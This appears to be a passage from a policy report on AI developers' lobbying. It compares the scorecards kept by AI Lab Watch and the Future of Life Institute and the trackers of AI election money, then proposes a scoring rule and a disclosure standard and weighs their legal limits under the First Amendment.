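The exits show that shareholder pressure can change who a company funds. Adam Kanzer of BNP Paribas, who filed the ExxonMobil resolution, told Hiar that the break with IPAA was "a testament to the importance of shareholder proposals". ExxonMobil examined its associations only because shareholders had voted for a report, which supports his view. But the company also cited disagreements with IPAA beyond climate.

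Evidence from the wider campaign is less clear. The share of target companies whose overall lobbying was misaligned fell by 5% in 2024, to 23%, and a record 69 of the 165 reported on how they dealt with conflicts with their associations. InfluenceMap credits investor pressure and attributes most of the improvement to the associations' lobbying rather than the companies' own. However, the sample included no untargeted companies to show how much would have changed anyway. A better test would compare companies where a lobbying resolution narrowly passed with companies where one narrowly failed, but there have been too few votes for a firm answer.

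Progress then stalled. In October 2025, Climate Action 100+ (2025) reported that the share of companies meeting InfluenceMap's criteria for actual lobbying had fallen from 4% to 2%, a difference of only three or four companies. More worryingly, an InfluenceMap analyst said the quality of lobbying disclosures in North America had fallen by more than 20% in a year.

By then some large investors had pulled back. In February 2024 State Street's asset management arm left the campaign, and BlackRock moved its membership to its international business. Total membership hardly changed, at 617 in 2021 and "over 600" in 2025, but losing a large asset manager matters more in a shareholder vote than losing a small pension fund. The slowdown in 2025 might be a delayed effect of these departures. It might also reflect the change in American politics, which gave companies less reason to advertise support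 for climate laws. The scores aren't enough to tell the two explanations apart. Ceres' *North American investors are forging ahead on climate action, just more quietly* (2026) argues that most large investors in the region have kept managing climate risks, though quiet investors put less public pressure on a company.

Support for other climate resolutions had already dropped. *Investors miss opportunity to urge ExxonMobil and Chevron to drive down emissions*, by the activist group Follow This, reports that votes for the group's proposals on cutting emissions fell from 28% in 2022 to 11% at ExxonMobil, and from 33% to 10% at Chevron. In 2024 ExxonMobil asked a Texas court to block another of the group's resolutions instead of appealing to regulators, the usual route. Follow This withdrew the resolution because it feared a dangerous precedent, according to Reuters' *Investors withdraw Exxon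 climate proposal after court complaint*. These resolutions demanded changes to the business itself, so they are only indirect evidence about lobbying disclosure. But a small shareholder that fears a lawsuit may not file a resolution of any kind.

In April 2026 the campaign put InfluenceMap in charge of all its lobbying measures (Climate Action 100+, 2026). Another research group had previously run a yes-or-no check on whether a company had made any commitment or disclosure. Dropping that check removes an easy way for a company to look good.

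### Shareholder pressure on AI developers

Ceres noted in 2021 that shareholder resolutions could not win a majority at companies where insiders hold enough shares to block them. Meta is one such company, because Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each. Alphabet's two founders hold similar shares and together control about half the votes. Amazon and Microsoft have no shares with extra votes, so a lobbying resolution could pass there, as one did at Chevron.

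When a controlling founder opposes a resolution, the overall result greatly understates its support among other shareholders. If the founder casts 60% of the votes against it, everyone else votes, and the resolution gets 20% overall, it has won half of the votes the founder doesn't control. Campaigners should publish the result among outside shareholders, because the overall result can never show a majority while the founder is opposed. A founder can ignore both figures, but a board may find it awkward to refuse to tell the holders of half the outside votes which associations the company pays.

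Anthropic's shares have traded publicly only since November 2026. To put a proposal on the ballot, a shareholder must have held at least $25,000 of a company's shares for one year, $15,000 for two or $2,000 for three, under thresholds the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2020. Unless the SEC loosens these thresholds, an investor who first bought shares at the listing can't file before November 2027, and a vote would probably have to wait until 2028. Investors can write to the board much sooner, as they did at ExxonMobil. Anthropic already publishes many of its policy positions, so investors would learn more by asking which associations it belongs to, what it pays them and what it does when they oppose bills it supports.

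OpenAI was still preparing to sell shares to the public in September 2026. The SEC's rule doesn't let shareholders put proposals on the ballot until a company is listed, but large investors can ask for a yearly lobbying review before they agree to buy shares. Because OpenAI needs their money at that point, these investors may have more influence then than they would later through a non-binding vote. OpenAI's staff have already applied pressure without a vote by objecting to Greg Brockman's super PAC donations.

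## Scorecards of AI companies' policy positions

AI has no equivalent of LobbyMap. The nearest substitutes are a website that its author stopped updating in 2025, one indicator in a broader safety index, and several trackers of election money. None of them gives a company a separate score for its lobbying, and the two that record companies' positions on bills conflict on some of the best-documented cases.

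### AI Lab Watch

Zach Stein-Perlman ran AI Lab Watch, a website that grades developers' safety practices, alone and without funding. In a July 2025 version of the scorecard, Stein-Perlman (2025) rated seven companies in categories such as planning and sharing information about risks. Anthropic got 35% for sharing information about risks and Meta got 0%. He weighted the categories by importance for safety and called the scores and weights "largely judgment calls".

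Policy advocacy was not one of the categories, so opposing safety bills would not have lowered a company's score. Stein-Perlman kept a separate page on advocacy, with links to the companies' letters and statements. It covered the EU AI Act, SB 1047, SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, preemption and the super PACs. The page relied on public information, though Stein-Perlman suspected that companies opposed regulation more strongly in private.

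The site was last updated on 15 September 2025, two weeks before Governor Newsom signed SB 53, so it does not cover OpenAI's move toward binding rules in 2026. Stein-Perlman now researches donation opportunities.

### How the AI Safety Index counts policy engagement

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* is broader and more recent. Its fourth edition, from July 2026, grades nine companies using 37 indicators in six areas. For the indicator "Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations", the institute's staff use public statements and news reports to list what each company and its trade groups have said about the main bills. A panel of seven outside experts then assigns grades from A to F.

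Policy engagement is one of ten indicators in an area called Information Sharing, and each expert gives the whole area a single grade, weighting the indicators however they like. The institute averages the experts' grades for each area and then averages the six areas. If the experts weighted all ten indicators equally, policy engagement would make up one-sixtieth of the total. A company that went from an F to an A on it would then gain only 0.07 points overall, while Anthropic leads OpenAI by 0.38 points.

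The published grades therefore contain almost no information about lobbying. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a B− for Information Sharing, although the Future of Life Institute advised both to "align public-policy positions with stated safety commitments". That advice is the demand for lobbying alignment, but the institute attached no score to it. News coverage such as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the overall grades.

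The grading scale, like LobbyMap's, rewards support for regulation rather than consistency. A company gets an A if it "publicly and legislatively advocates for stronger safety and accountability standards" and an F if its messaging undermines regulation.

The entries have surprising gaps. The July edition lists Greg Brockman's role in Leading the Future under OpenAI and Anthropic's first $20 million gift to Public First Action under Anthropic, but it omits the $65 million Meta put into its own super PACs. It credits OpenAI with endorsing Illinois's SB 315 but omits the company's earlier support for SB 3444, a bill to shield developers from liability. It has no entry for Anthropic on the RAISE Act, which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had publicly criticised. It also attributes OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 partly to the bill's third-party evaluations, which OpenAI's letter to Senator Wiener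 did not discuss. The omissions make Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic look better, while the attribution makes OpenAI look worse, so these problems seem to come from thin research rather than bias.

### Two letters, two readings of each

In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute listed OpenAI as having "no public stance" on SB 53, while AI Lab Watch listed it as opposed. Both relied on the letter that OpenAI's Chris Lehane had sent Governor Newsom that August. The institute classified the letter as a position on preemption of state laws, but AI Lab Watch's Stein-Perlman classified it as a position on SB 53 and considered it deceptive. Transformer also interpreted the letter as asking for a "free pass to ignore California's regulations".

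The two scorers also disagree about Dario Amodei's August 2024 letter on SB 1047. The Future of Life Institute called it "cautious support". Stein-Perlman recorded Anthropic as neutral on the final bill and thought many people had read too much support into the letter. He reasoned that someone who considers a bill only slightly better than nothing may sensibly prefer to wait for a better one.

| Letter | Opinion of the bill | Request to the governor | Future of Life Institute | AI Lab Watch |
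|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, SB 53 | None; the letter does not name it | Treat developers as compliant if they sign the EU Code or a federal agreement | No public stance | Opposed |
| Anthropic, SB 1047 | Benefits "likely outweigh" costs, but "not certain" | None to sign or veto | Cautious support | Neutral |

Both disagreements arise because the institute coded what the company said about the bill, while Stein-Perlman coded what the company asked the governor to do. Neither published such a rule, so this is an inference from the entries.

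Stein-Perlman's approach is better for judging lobbying. Governors and legislators act on requests, and a scorer who looks only for stated opinions gives a company a better score if it leaves the bill's number out of its letter. But "opposed" is too blunt a label for OpenAI, which registered no position and might have accepted a law that exempted it. The letter would get a −1 on InfluenceMap's scale, where outright opposition gets a −2.

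The institute applied its apparent rule inconsistently. It recorded OpenAI as having lobbied to weaken the EU AI Act, based on reporting that the company had privately requested amendments. The paper containing that request also welcomed the EU's attempt at comprehensive legislation, so a scorer who coded only opinions would have counted it as support. The institute was right to look at the amendments, and it could have treated the SB 53 letter the same way.

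### Trade groups, dates and replies

The Index is also inconsistent about trade associations. It lists TechNet's opposition to SB 53 under Google alone, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were also members in 2024. When Tech:NYC, a New York technology association, and the CCIA opposed the RAISE Act, the institute wrote that Meta "opposed" the bill through affiliated groups, but for Google it wrote only that groups with ties to the company had opposed it. AI Lab Watch listed the associations separately and named the companies each one represented. That is fairer, though readers must still decide how much of an association's lobbying to attribute to each member.

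Most of the Index's policy entries give only a year, so readers can't tell whether a company backed a bill before the vote or after the governor signed it. That timing is the main issue in judging OpenAI's claim to have supported SB 53. The institute also copies old entries into new editions, sometimes without the links. The summer 2025 edition linked to Amodei's letter on SB 1047, but the 2026 edition repeats the description without the link.

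Exact dates would have helped with another entry. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it said it preferred federal rules, which the institute described as a departure from the company's earlier support for state action. But Amodei had already proposed a federal law that June, so Anthropic's position had changed less than the entry implies.

Companies have little chance to respond to the entries on their policy positions. The institute sends them a survey, but it covers whistleblowing, testing, internal use of models and safety frameworks, and has no section on lobbying. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai completed it in 2026, and xAI did not. Fortune (2025) had earlier reported that Meta was the only American company not responding. Companies can also email corrections, but the policy entries don't include any replies from them.

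Two editions a year are also too few to keep up with companies' policy positions. The institute stopped collecting evidence for the July edition on 3 June. OpenAI had published its blueprint for binding federal rules the day before, but the company's policy entry does not mention the blueprint. In August, OpenAI asked for SB 53 to be strengthened, so anyone reading the July edition in the autumn would still have found "no public stance" on that law.

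### Trackers of election money

Several groups began tracking AI money in the 2026 elections. They mainly use FEC filings, and they report dollars rather than scores.

Transformer's *About This Tracker* describes an automated system that collects new FEC filings every six hours. White expanded an existing tracker of cryptocurrency money to cover AI and renamed it Tech Influence Watch. In June the campaign group Demand Progress launched AI Money Watch, which it announced in *New Website Tracks AI Dark Money Campaign Spending* (2026). QuitGPT added a tracker to its campaign against Leading the Future.

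| Tracker | What it follows | Who runs it, and their interests |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy FEC Tracker | Federal spending by selected AI committees; donations by AI companies' employees | Transformer, a publication about AI; the tracker's page does not name its funders |
| Tech Influence Watch | Federal election money from AI and crypto | Molly White; funded by readers and takes no industry money |
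| AI Money Watch | Leading the Future only | Demand Progress, which campaigns for AI safeguards |
| Bleeding the Future's tracker | Politicians linked to Leading the Future's money | QuitGPT, which wants politicians to reject that money |
| *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* | Federal spending, plus state filings in Texas and Illinois | Anonymous; links to a pledge against AI money |

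Even adding up dollars requires choices. Tech Influence Watch and Transformer differ by almost $2 million on spending in support of Alex Bores, perhaps because they include different committees. Totals can also mislead because super PACs must report large election expenditures within a day or two but report donations much later. At one point in the campaign, Citation Needed therefore showed Public First's super PACs as having spent $20.8 million but raised only $9.2 million.

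Committees can also amend their filings. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* notes that Jobs and Democracy PAC, one of Public First's committees, reported $1 million of spending against the Illinois candidate Jesse Jackson Jr. and then amended every item to zero. Transformer's system automatically replaces old filings with amended ones, but a tracker updated by hand might miss the amendments.

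Gaps in coverage are a bigger problem for comparing companies. Transformer uses only federal filings and Citation Needed covers federal elections, but Meta set up its committees for state races, so a reader of either tracker could easily conclude that Meta had hardly taken part. A network can also give money to outside groups. Public First Action gave $500,000 to Abundant Future, a separate super PAC that spent $621,000 against Saikat Chakrabarti, a congressional candidate in California. A tracker that counted only Public First's own committees would miss that.

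The trackers also use different rules for attributing money to companies. Transformer groups individual donations by employer, which helps researchers find patterns but gives a junior engineer's donation the same label as an executive's. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* says OpenAI itself is "funneling" money into politics, although the known donations came from Greg and Anna Brockman. Citation Needed describes Public First's network as funded "chiefly" by Anthropic, but Public First's own figures put Anthropic's share at about a quarter by the end of June.

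AI Money Watch and QuitGPT's tracker cover only the network their organisers oppose. That is legitimate campaigning, and the filings they use are public, but neither can show whether a company that favours regulation spends its money in line with that position.

### The scorers' own interests

The Future of Life Institute takes sides on the laws in its Index. It supported SB 53 and campaigns for an international agreement on AI. When it released the previous edition, its president, Max Tegmark, complained that American AI companies "continue lobbying against binding safety standards", The American Bazaar reported. Elon Musk, whose company xAI the Index grades, gave the institute $10 million in 2015. xAI got an F, and there is no sign that the donation helped its grade.

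Two of the ten indicators in Information Sharing measure cooperation with the institute. One gives companies credit for answering its survey, and the other for endorsing its 2025 statement, which calls for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public supports building it. If all ten indicators had equal weight, these two would together count for twice as much as everything a company did on legislation. The survey indicator is defensible because the answers provide useful information, but the one for endorsing the statement is harder to justify because a company can support strict safety laws without supporting a ban.

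One of the panel's seven members is Sneha Revanur, the founder and president of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53 and received a subpoena from OpenAI. The institute says it chose panellists partly for their "absence of conflicts of interest", which is hard to accept in Revanur's case when the panel grades OpenAI. Averaging limits the effect of any one grade, but the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check how much hers mattered.

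These interests don't explain the disagreement over SB 53. The institute had campaigned for the bill but gave OpenAI the milder entry. Stein-Perlman wrote the harsher entry, although the bill seemed to him too weak to make much difference.

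## Designing a lobbying tracker and disclosure standard for AI developers

AI Lab Watch and the Future of Life Institute scored OpenAI's letter on SB 53 differently because neither had published a rule for interpreting it. A tracker devoted to AI lobbying would need such rules, but it would first need a benchmark. Choosing one is the hardest decision, because governments have not agreed on a goal for AI comparable to the temperature limits in the Paris Agreement. The tracker could use each company's own statements, commitments that companies and governments share, or expert judgement as its benchmark.

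### Three possible benchmarks

A tracker that compares a company's lobbying with its own stated positions doesn't have to decide which policies are good, and the company can hardly object to the standard. These positions are often specific enough to compare with a bill. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the published policies of 12 companies. The policies share several elements, including security for model weights, capability thresholds that trigger new safeguards, and conditions for halting a release. If a bill requires one of these things, the tracker can easily show that the company has already endorsed it in principle. But the tracker can't show a contradiction if a company has only ever called for "balanced regulation", because any lobbying could be consistent with that.

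The Seoul commitments of 2024 and the EU's Code of Practice don't depend on any one company's wording. In Seoul, companies agreed to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, with input from "trusted actors" such as their home governments. But *New voluntary commitments*, a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the text doesn't settle where those thresholds should be or whether a company's safeguards are good enough. It also criticizes the text for not addressing the risks of companies using AI internally to develop more AI. The Seoul commitments also offer no standard for judging positions on penalties or liability. The Code is more detailed, but companies lobbied over its drafts, so it may already reflect some of the influence the tracker is meant to measure.

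*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing AI has to the reports of the UN's climate panel, the IPCC. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. But it makes no specific policy recommendations, so it can't settle whether a company should have supported SB 53. A newer UN body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, released a preliminary report in July 2026 and will publish its first full one in 2027 (United Nations, 2026), but it describes its mandate as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". The IPCC has the same restriction, but its findings still work as a benchmark because governments have agreed on a temperature goal and scientists can calculate which policies would meet it.

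The safety report is more useful for checking factual claims. In 2024 the Chamber of Progress called SB 1047 "based on science fiction fantasies". In the report, Bengio and colleagues found that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the report's industry reviewers, so an association they fund would struggle to dismiss it as uninformed. A tracker could flag claims like the Chamber's without scoring them.

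Experts can judge an amendment or a new kind of bill that no earlier commitment covers. But they disagree with one another, and the companies they score may reasonably ask who chose them, as companies could also ask about the Future of Life Institute's panel.

The tracker should probably measure a company's consistency against its own statements, and its support for safety rules against the shared commitments. Experts would then only need to decide whether a requested change would remove one of the shared duties, and they should publish their reasons.

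### Why one score is not enough

If a tracker measured only consistency, a company's safest strategy would be to oppose all regulation openly or say nothing specific about it, because a company that promises nothing can't be inconsistent. If the tracker measured only support for regulation, it couldn't distinguish a company that had always opposed binding rules from one that asked for them in public and fought them in private, even though only the second misled people.

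The tracker should therefore show the two scores side by side without averaging them. The consistency score should compare each request with the most specific relevant statement the company had made by that date. Later statements shouldn't count, because a company could use them to excuse what it did earlier. If the company had said nothing relevant, the entry should stay blank. A company with fewer than three scored entries should be listed as "not enough evidence" instead of getting a consistency score, so that it can't earn a perfect score by staying silent.

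### A scoring rule

Both scores could use LobbyMap's scale from −2 to +2. For support, a company gets +2 if it asks for a bill to be passed or made stricter while the outcome is still open. General or qualified support gets +1, as does signing a voluntary code. An unclear position gets 0. A request to remove one of the shared duties or exempt the company from it gets −1, and outright opposition or refusal gets −2. For consistency, a request gets +2 if it fully matches the company's earlier statements and −2 if it contradicts them.

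The tracker should weight evidence by type and age. A request to officials or money spent on elections could have a weight of 3, a public position on a particular bill or code 2, and a general statement 1. Evidence would keep its full weight for the first year, 75% in the second, 50% in the third, and 25% in the fourth and fifth, after which it would no longer count.

| Situation | Rule |
|---|---|
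| The company says nothing about a bill | Leave the entry blank, and publish the share of listed bills on which the company took a position |
| It asks for amendments | Score the bill as it would read if legislators accepted all of them |
| Its trade association lobbies | Score this separately; in a combined total, count it at half weight if the member was silent and not at all if the member publicly disagreed |
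| An executive gives to a political group | Score this separately, and only if the executive helps set policy and the group works on AI rules |
| It changes its mind | Keep both positions, with dates; if it withdraws a position before the bill passes, move that score one point toward zero |
| It praises a bill after the governor signs it | No score |

The tracker should cover a list of bills fixed in advance, for example every frontier safety or liability bill that gets a legislative hearing. Two people should score each item independently and publish how often they agree. Companies should get two weeks to reply, and their replies should appear beside the entries.

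### OpenAI and Meta on the same five events

The scores below illustrate the method and are not a verdict on either company. They cover only five events, and one person read the evidence and assigned them. The weights depend on the type of evidence and its age in December 2026.

| Event | Weight | OpenAI, support | OpenAI, consistency | Meta, support | Meta, consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
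| SB 1047 (2024) | 1.5 | −2 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | 1.5 | +1 | +2 | −2 | +2 |
| SB 53 (2025) | 2.25 | −1 | −1 | – | – |
| Illinois's SB 315 (2026) | 3 | +2 | +2 | – | – |
| Company money for elections (2026) | 3 | – | – | −1 | +2 |
| Score out of 100 | | 57 | 66 | 19 | 94 |

OpenAI gets −1 for consistency on both California bills. The bills were milder than the licences Sam Altman had asked Congress for, which would justify −2, but the company had also long said that the rules should be federal. Meta's entry for SB 53 is blank because the company praised the law only after Governor Newsom signed it. Its election spending gets −1 because its super PACs oppose state AI bills in general and haven't singled out safety bills.

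The calculation follows LobbyMap's method. OpenAI's weighted support entries (−3 + 1.5 − 2.25 + 6) add up to 2.25. Dividing that by the total weight of 8.25 gives an average of 0.27, which converts to 57 out of 100.

Meta is far more consistent than OpenAI but far less supportive of safety rules. A consistency score alone would have put Meta well ahead. The next table shows how the support scores change with different choices.

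| Change to the method | OpenAI, support | Meta, support |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57 | 19 |
| Count old evidence as much as new | 48 | 19 |
| Add Greg Brockman's gift to Leading the Future, at −2 and a weight of 3 | 42 | 19 |
| Add trade associations where the company was silent | 57 | 13 |
| Use experts who also value liability, which brings in Illinois's SB 3444 | 48 | 19 |
| Use experts who think SB 1047 was too hard on open models | 57 | 25 |

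SB 3444, the bill to shield developers from liability, doesn't appear in the main table because the Seoul commitments don't cover liability. OpenAI's support for it would score −2, or −1 after its withdrawal. The trade association row uses the CCIA, which opposed both SB 53 and SB 315.

OpenAI ranks above Meta in every version, so that result is fairly robust. But OpenAI's score runs from 42 to 57, on both sides of the midpoint, and a letter grade would hide that variation. The tracker should publish a range and let readers change the weights.

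The choice of events matters as much as the weights. Anthropic would get a support score of 91 on the four events in the table that involve a bill or code. Adding its co-founder Jack Clark's criticism of New York's RAISE Act at −1 would lower the score to 81. The score would fall from 91 to 82 if experts gave −1 to Anthropic's request to remove most of SB 1047's pre-harm enforcement. OpenAI would lose nothing on the RAISE Act because it spoke up only after the bill became law. The rule therefore sometimes penalises a company for speaking while its competitors stay quiet, so the tracker should publish the share of bills on which each company took a position.

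### What a company should disclose

The scores would be more reliable if companies published what they asked for. The standard below has eight fields, which a company would fill in for each bill or rule it tried to influence.

| Field | What the company publishes | How an outsider can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Bill or rule | Its number, jurisdiction and version | Compare with lobbying reports that list bills |
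| Position | Support, oppose, either of these "if amended", or neutral, with the date of any change | Legislative committees' lists of supporters and opponents |
| Amendments sought | The wording it wanted added or removed, including requests made in conversation | Compare with later versions of the bill; ask the bill's sponsor |
| Letters | The full text, with a reason for anything removed | Requests for documents from governors, agencies and EU institutions |
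| Trade associations | Dues, board seats, and any disagreement over a listed bill | Membership lists and the associations' own letters |
| Political payments | Payments to PACs, super PACs and dark-money groups, with gifts by executives who set policy listed apart | Federal and state election filings |
| Responsible officer | The executive who signs the disclosure | Compare with who signs letters and meets officials |
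| Deadline | Five working days after each request, plus a yearly review | Dates on the documents and the bill's timetable |

The amendments field would reveal the most. If OpenAI had used this standard in August 2025, its entry for SB 53 would have given its position as "none registered" and listed the alternative way to comply that it requested under amendments. Readers wouldn't have had to work out whether OpenAI's letter, which never mentioned SB 53, was about that bill.

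The deadline has to be short because bills can change quickly. Legislators removed the audits from SB 53 about a week before the final vote. Under a five-day rule, any company that had asked for that change would have had to disclose the request by the day before the vote, while a quarterly report would have come weeks later.

Outsiders could check some fields more easily than others. Congress is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, so they would need the senator's office to confirm what a company asked a senator for. Associations' public tax returns show their total income from dues but not what each member paid. No public filing can confirm a company's claim that it has given nothing to a dark-money group. An independent auditor with access to the company's accounts could check the dues and payments, and the responsible officer could sign a statement that the list is complete.

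InfluenceMap has shown that outside checks can work on a large scale, at least for public lobbying. It has compared nearly 250 climate lobbying reviews from over 100 companies with sources such as consultation responses, investor calls and news reports.

### Companies may say less

Critics could fairly worry that a tracker would lead companies to stop making promises, because a company that expects to be judged harshly for hypocrisy may decide that promising nothing is safer. In *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (2017), the psychologist Jillian Jordan and colleagues found that people thought worse of someone who condemned a behaviour and secretly did it than of someone who simply lied about doing it. The Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us* explains that people object mainly to the false impression of virtue, and less to the inconsistency.

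Some companies have done something similar with environmental achievements. In an article for the LSE's business blog, Chad Carlos and Ben Lewis describe their study of companies that qualified for the Dow Jones Sustainability Index between 1999 and 2014. Most publicised their membership, and the share that did so rose from 15% to 78%. But companies that had recently had an oil spill, an environmental lawsuit or similar trouble tended not to mention their membership. The chipmaker Advanced Micro Devices was a member for 14 years in a row and publicised this in all but the two years when it faced a lawsuit over a new campus. Carlos and Lewis warn campaigners that monitoring companies can "stifle the very practices they intend to encourage".

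Evidence that companies in general are going quiet about their climate goals, often called greenhushing, is weaker. Grist reported a survey by the climate consultancy South Pole in which about 70% of sustainability-minded companies were hiding their climate goals. NewClimate Institute's *Greenhushing* criticises South Pole's surveys for relying on companies' unverified answers. The institute examined more than 70 corporate climate strategies and found no such trend. It mostly saw companies dropping carbon-neutrality claims they couldn't support, which it welcomed. However, its sample of large companies was narrow, and companies that hide their plans well are hard to study.

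Companies can also stay quiet because they fear the government, rather than because they fear being called hypocrites. Trellis' *Why 2025 was the year of greenhushing* (2025) describes an employee of a company with many electric vehicles who declined publicity because "Trump hates EVs". AI developers might likewise stop supporting safety laws in public if an administration disliked those laws, with or without a tracker.

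A high score could even discourage some companies. *Avoiding the Appearance of Virtue* (Lewis and Carlos, 2022) examines why some organisations do worse after a good rating, at a time when many investors expect companies to put shareholders first. A newly listed AI developer might not want its investors to read that it leads the industry in asking for costly regulation. But Carlos told Allen, in *BYU Marriott Study Shows When Good Corporate Ratings Are a Bad Thing*, that ratings can produce social change over decades.

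These findings justify careful design, but they aren't a good reason to drop the tracker. The public loses very little if a company stops saying "we welcome regulation" while lobbying as before. Losing specific promises, such as a commitment to support mandatory testing, would matter more. But AI developers have commercial and political reasons to make such promises, including reassuring customers and influencing the rules they will have to follow. A company that followed the standard would also have to disclose its requests to officials, even if it stopped making public statements.

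The tracker should also reward candour. Jordan and colleagues found that people did not think badly of hypocrites who admitted to the behaviour they condemned. The study was about individuals, so the finding may not apply to companies. Still, a developer that writes "we asked for this change, and it conflicts with what we said in 2023" should get credit for disclosure even if its consistency score falls.

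### Private talks with legislators

Publishing every request could also make negotiations worse. A developer might publicly support a bill while privately asking the sponsor to fix an expensive clause that adds no safety. If the developer had to publish that request immediately, opponents could quote it as proof that even supporters thought the bill was flawed. Legislators also need to be able to ask a company's engineers what changing a definition would do, without the answer becoming a news story.

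Anthropic's experience suggests that companies can bear the disadvantages of disclosure. Its detailed letter on SB 1047 became public while legislators were still amending the bill, and the company still won several of the changes it wanted. That is only one case, and companies that preferred to complain about SB 53 privately in Senator Wiener's office presumably saw some advantage in doing so.

The standard can protect the more useful conversations between companies and legislators by covering only what a company asks for. The company wouldn't have to publish its answers to a legislator's technical questions, or anything a legislator said. It could also withhold security details and information about unreleased products, as SB 53 already allows for safety frameworks. Lobbyists might disguise requests as technical advice, so the responsible officer should have to treat any suggested wording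 as a request.

### What US law allows a government to require

The First Amendment protects lobbying and limits the government's power to compel speech, but courts have accepted a good deal of mandatory lobbying disclosure. A 2007 federal law requires lobbying groups to name any organisation that contributes more than $5,000 toward their lobbying and actively participates in it, as the legal blog Point of Order (2009) explains. The D.C. Circuit upheld this rule in *National Association of Manufacturers v. Taylor* (2009) under strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test. The opinion quotes a 1954 Supreme Court decision that called it "a vital national interest" for the public to know who pays for lobbying and how much.

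That precedent is encouraging but limited. The rule covers who funds and directs the lobbying, not what they ask for, and members who only pay dues can stay unnamed. The Supreme Court has also become more protective of donors since then. In 2021 it struck down a California rule that made charities report their major donors to the state, because the rule was too broad for its purpose.

A more recent ruling suggests where a disclosure law might go too far. On 9 November 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled on two of the state's climate disclosure laws challenged by the US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the court let the state require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. But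 it held that requiring them to report emissions elsewhere in their supply chains, or their climate-related financial risks, probably violates the First Amendment. FBT Gibbons' *Ninth Circuit's January 9, 2026 Hearing on SB 261*, written before the ruling, described the emerging line as between "compelled data and compelled narrative".

Most fields in the standard record facts about what the company itself did, such as a bill number, a position, the text of an amendment or a payment. A law that required companies to explain how their lobbying fits their safety commitments would look more like the risk reports the court blocked. One that required them to describe everything their trade associations did might meet the same objection as the supply-chain rule. A legislature could reduce both risks by requiring companies to disclose only their own dues, board seats and stated disagreements.

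The climate ruling is preliminary and doesn't concern lobbying, so these are only guesses about how judges would treat an AI lobbying law. Someone would almost certainly challenge such a law in court, as xAI has already done with a California law that requires developers to disclose what is in their training data. A district court refused to block that law, and xAI appealed, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

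### Voluntary, contractual and legal routes

A company could adopt the standard voluntarily now and include explanations that a law probably can't demand, such as why it stayed in an association that opposed a bill it supported. But the companies with the most to hide are the least likely to volunteer. After years of investor pressure on climate lobbying, InfluenceMap concluded that "voluntary action alone is insufficient". It found that over a third of the European companies it assessed give strong accounts of their direct lobbying, far above the worldwide share, and it thinks EU reporting rules and investors probably explain the difference.

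AI developers would find it harder to abandon lobbying disclosure if it were required by contract rather than promised voluntarily. Large investors could make disclosure a condition of buying shares before OpenAI goes public, and universities or hospital groups could ask for it when they license a model. The First Amendment doesn't restrict such agreements between private parties, though it does limit the conditions a government can attach to its own purchases. The main weakness is enforcement, because only the parties can sue, and an investor would struggle to prove that a missing disclosure had cost it money. The contract should therefore specify a remedy, such as an independent review at the company's expense. It should also require the company to publish its disclosures, since otherwise only the investor might see them.

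Only a law would reach every developer, including those that won't disclose their lobbying voluntarily and don't depend on investors or customers who ask them to. It would also take the longest, and the companies it covered could lobby to weaken it. Campaign Legal Center wants stronger disclosure rules for election money, but argues that transparency won't be enough while companies and billionaires can spend without limit.

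A modest law would be easier to pass and to defend in court. Congress could add two boxes to the quarterly lobbying report, one for the position a company took on each bill and one for the changes it requested. California, where most of these companies are based, could do the same with its own form. Quarterly reports would still arrive too late for many votes, so campaigners would have to keep asking companies to publish sooner.
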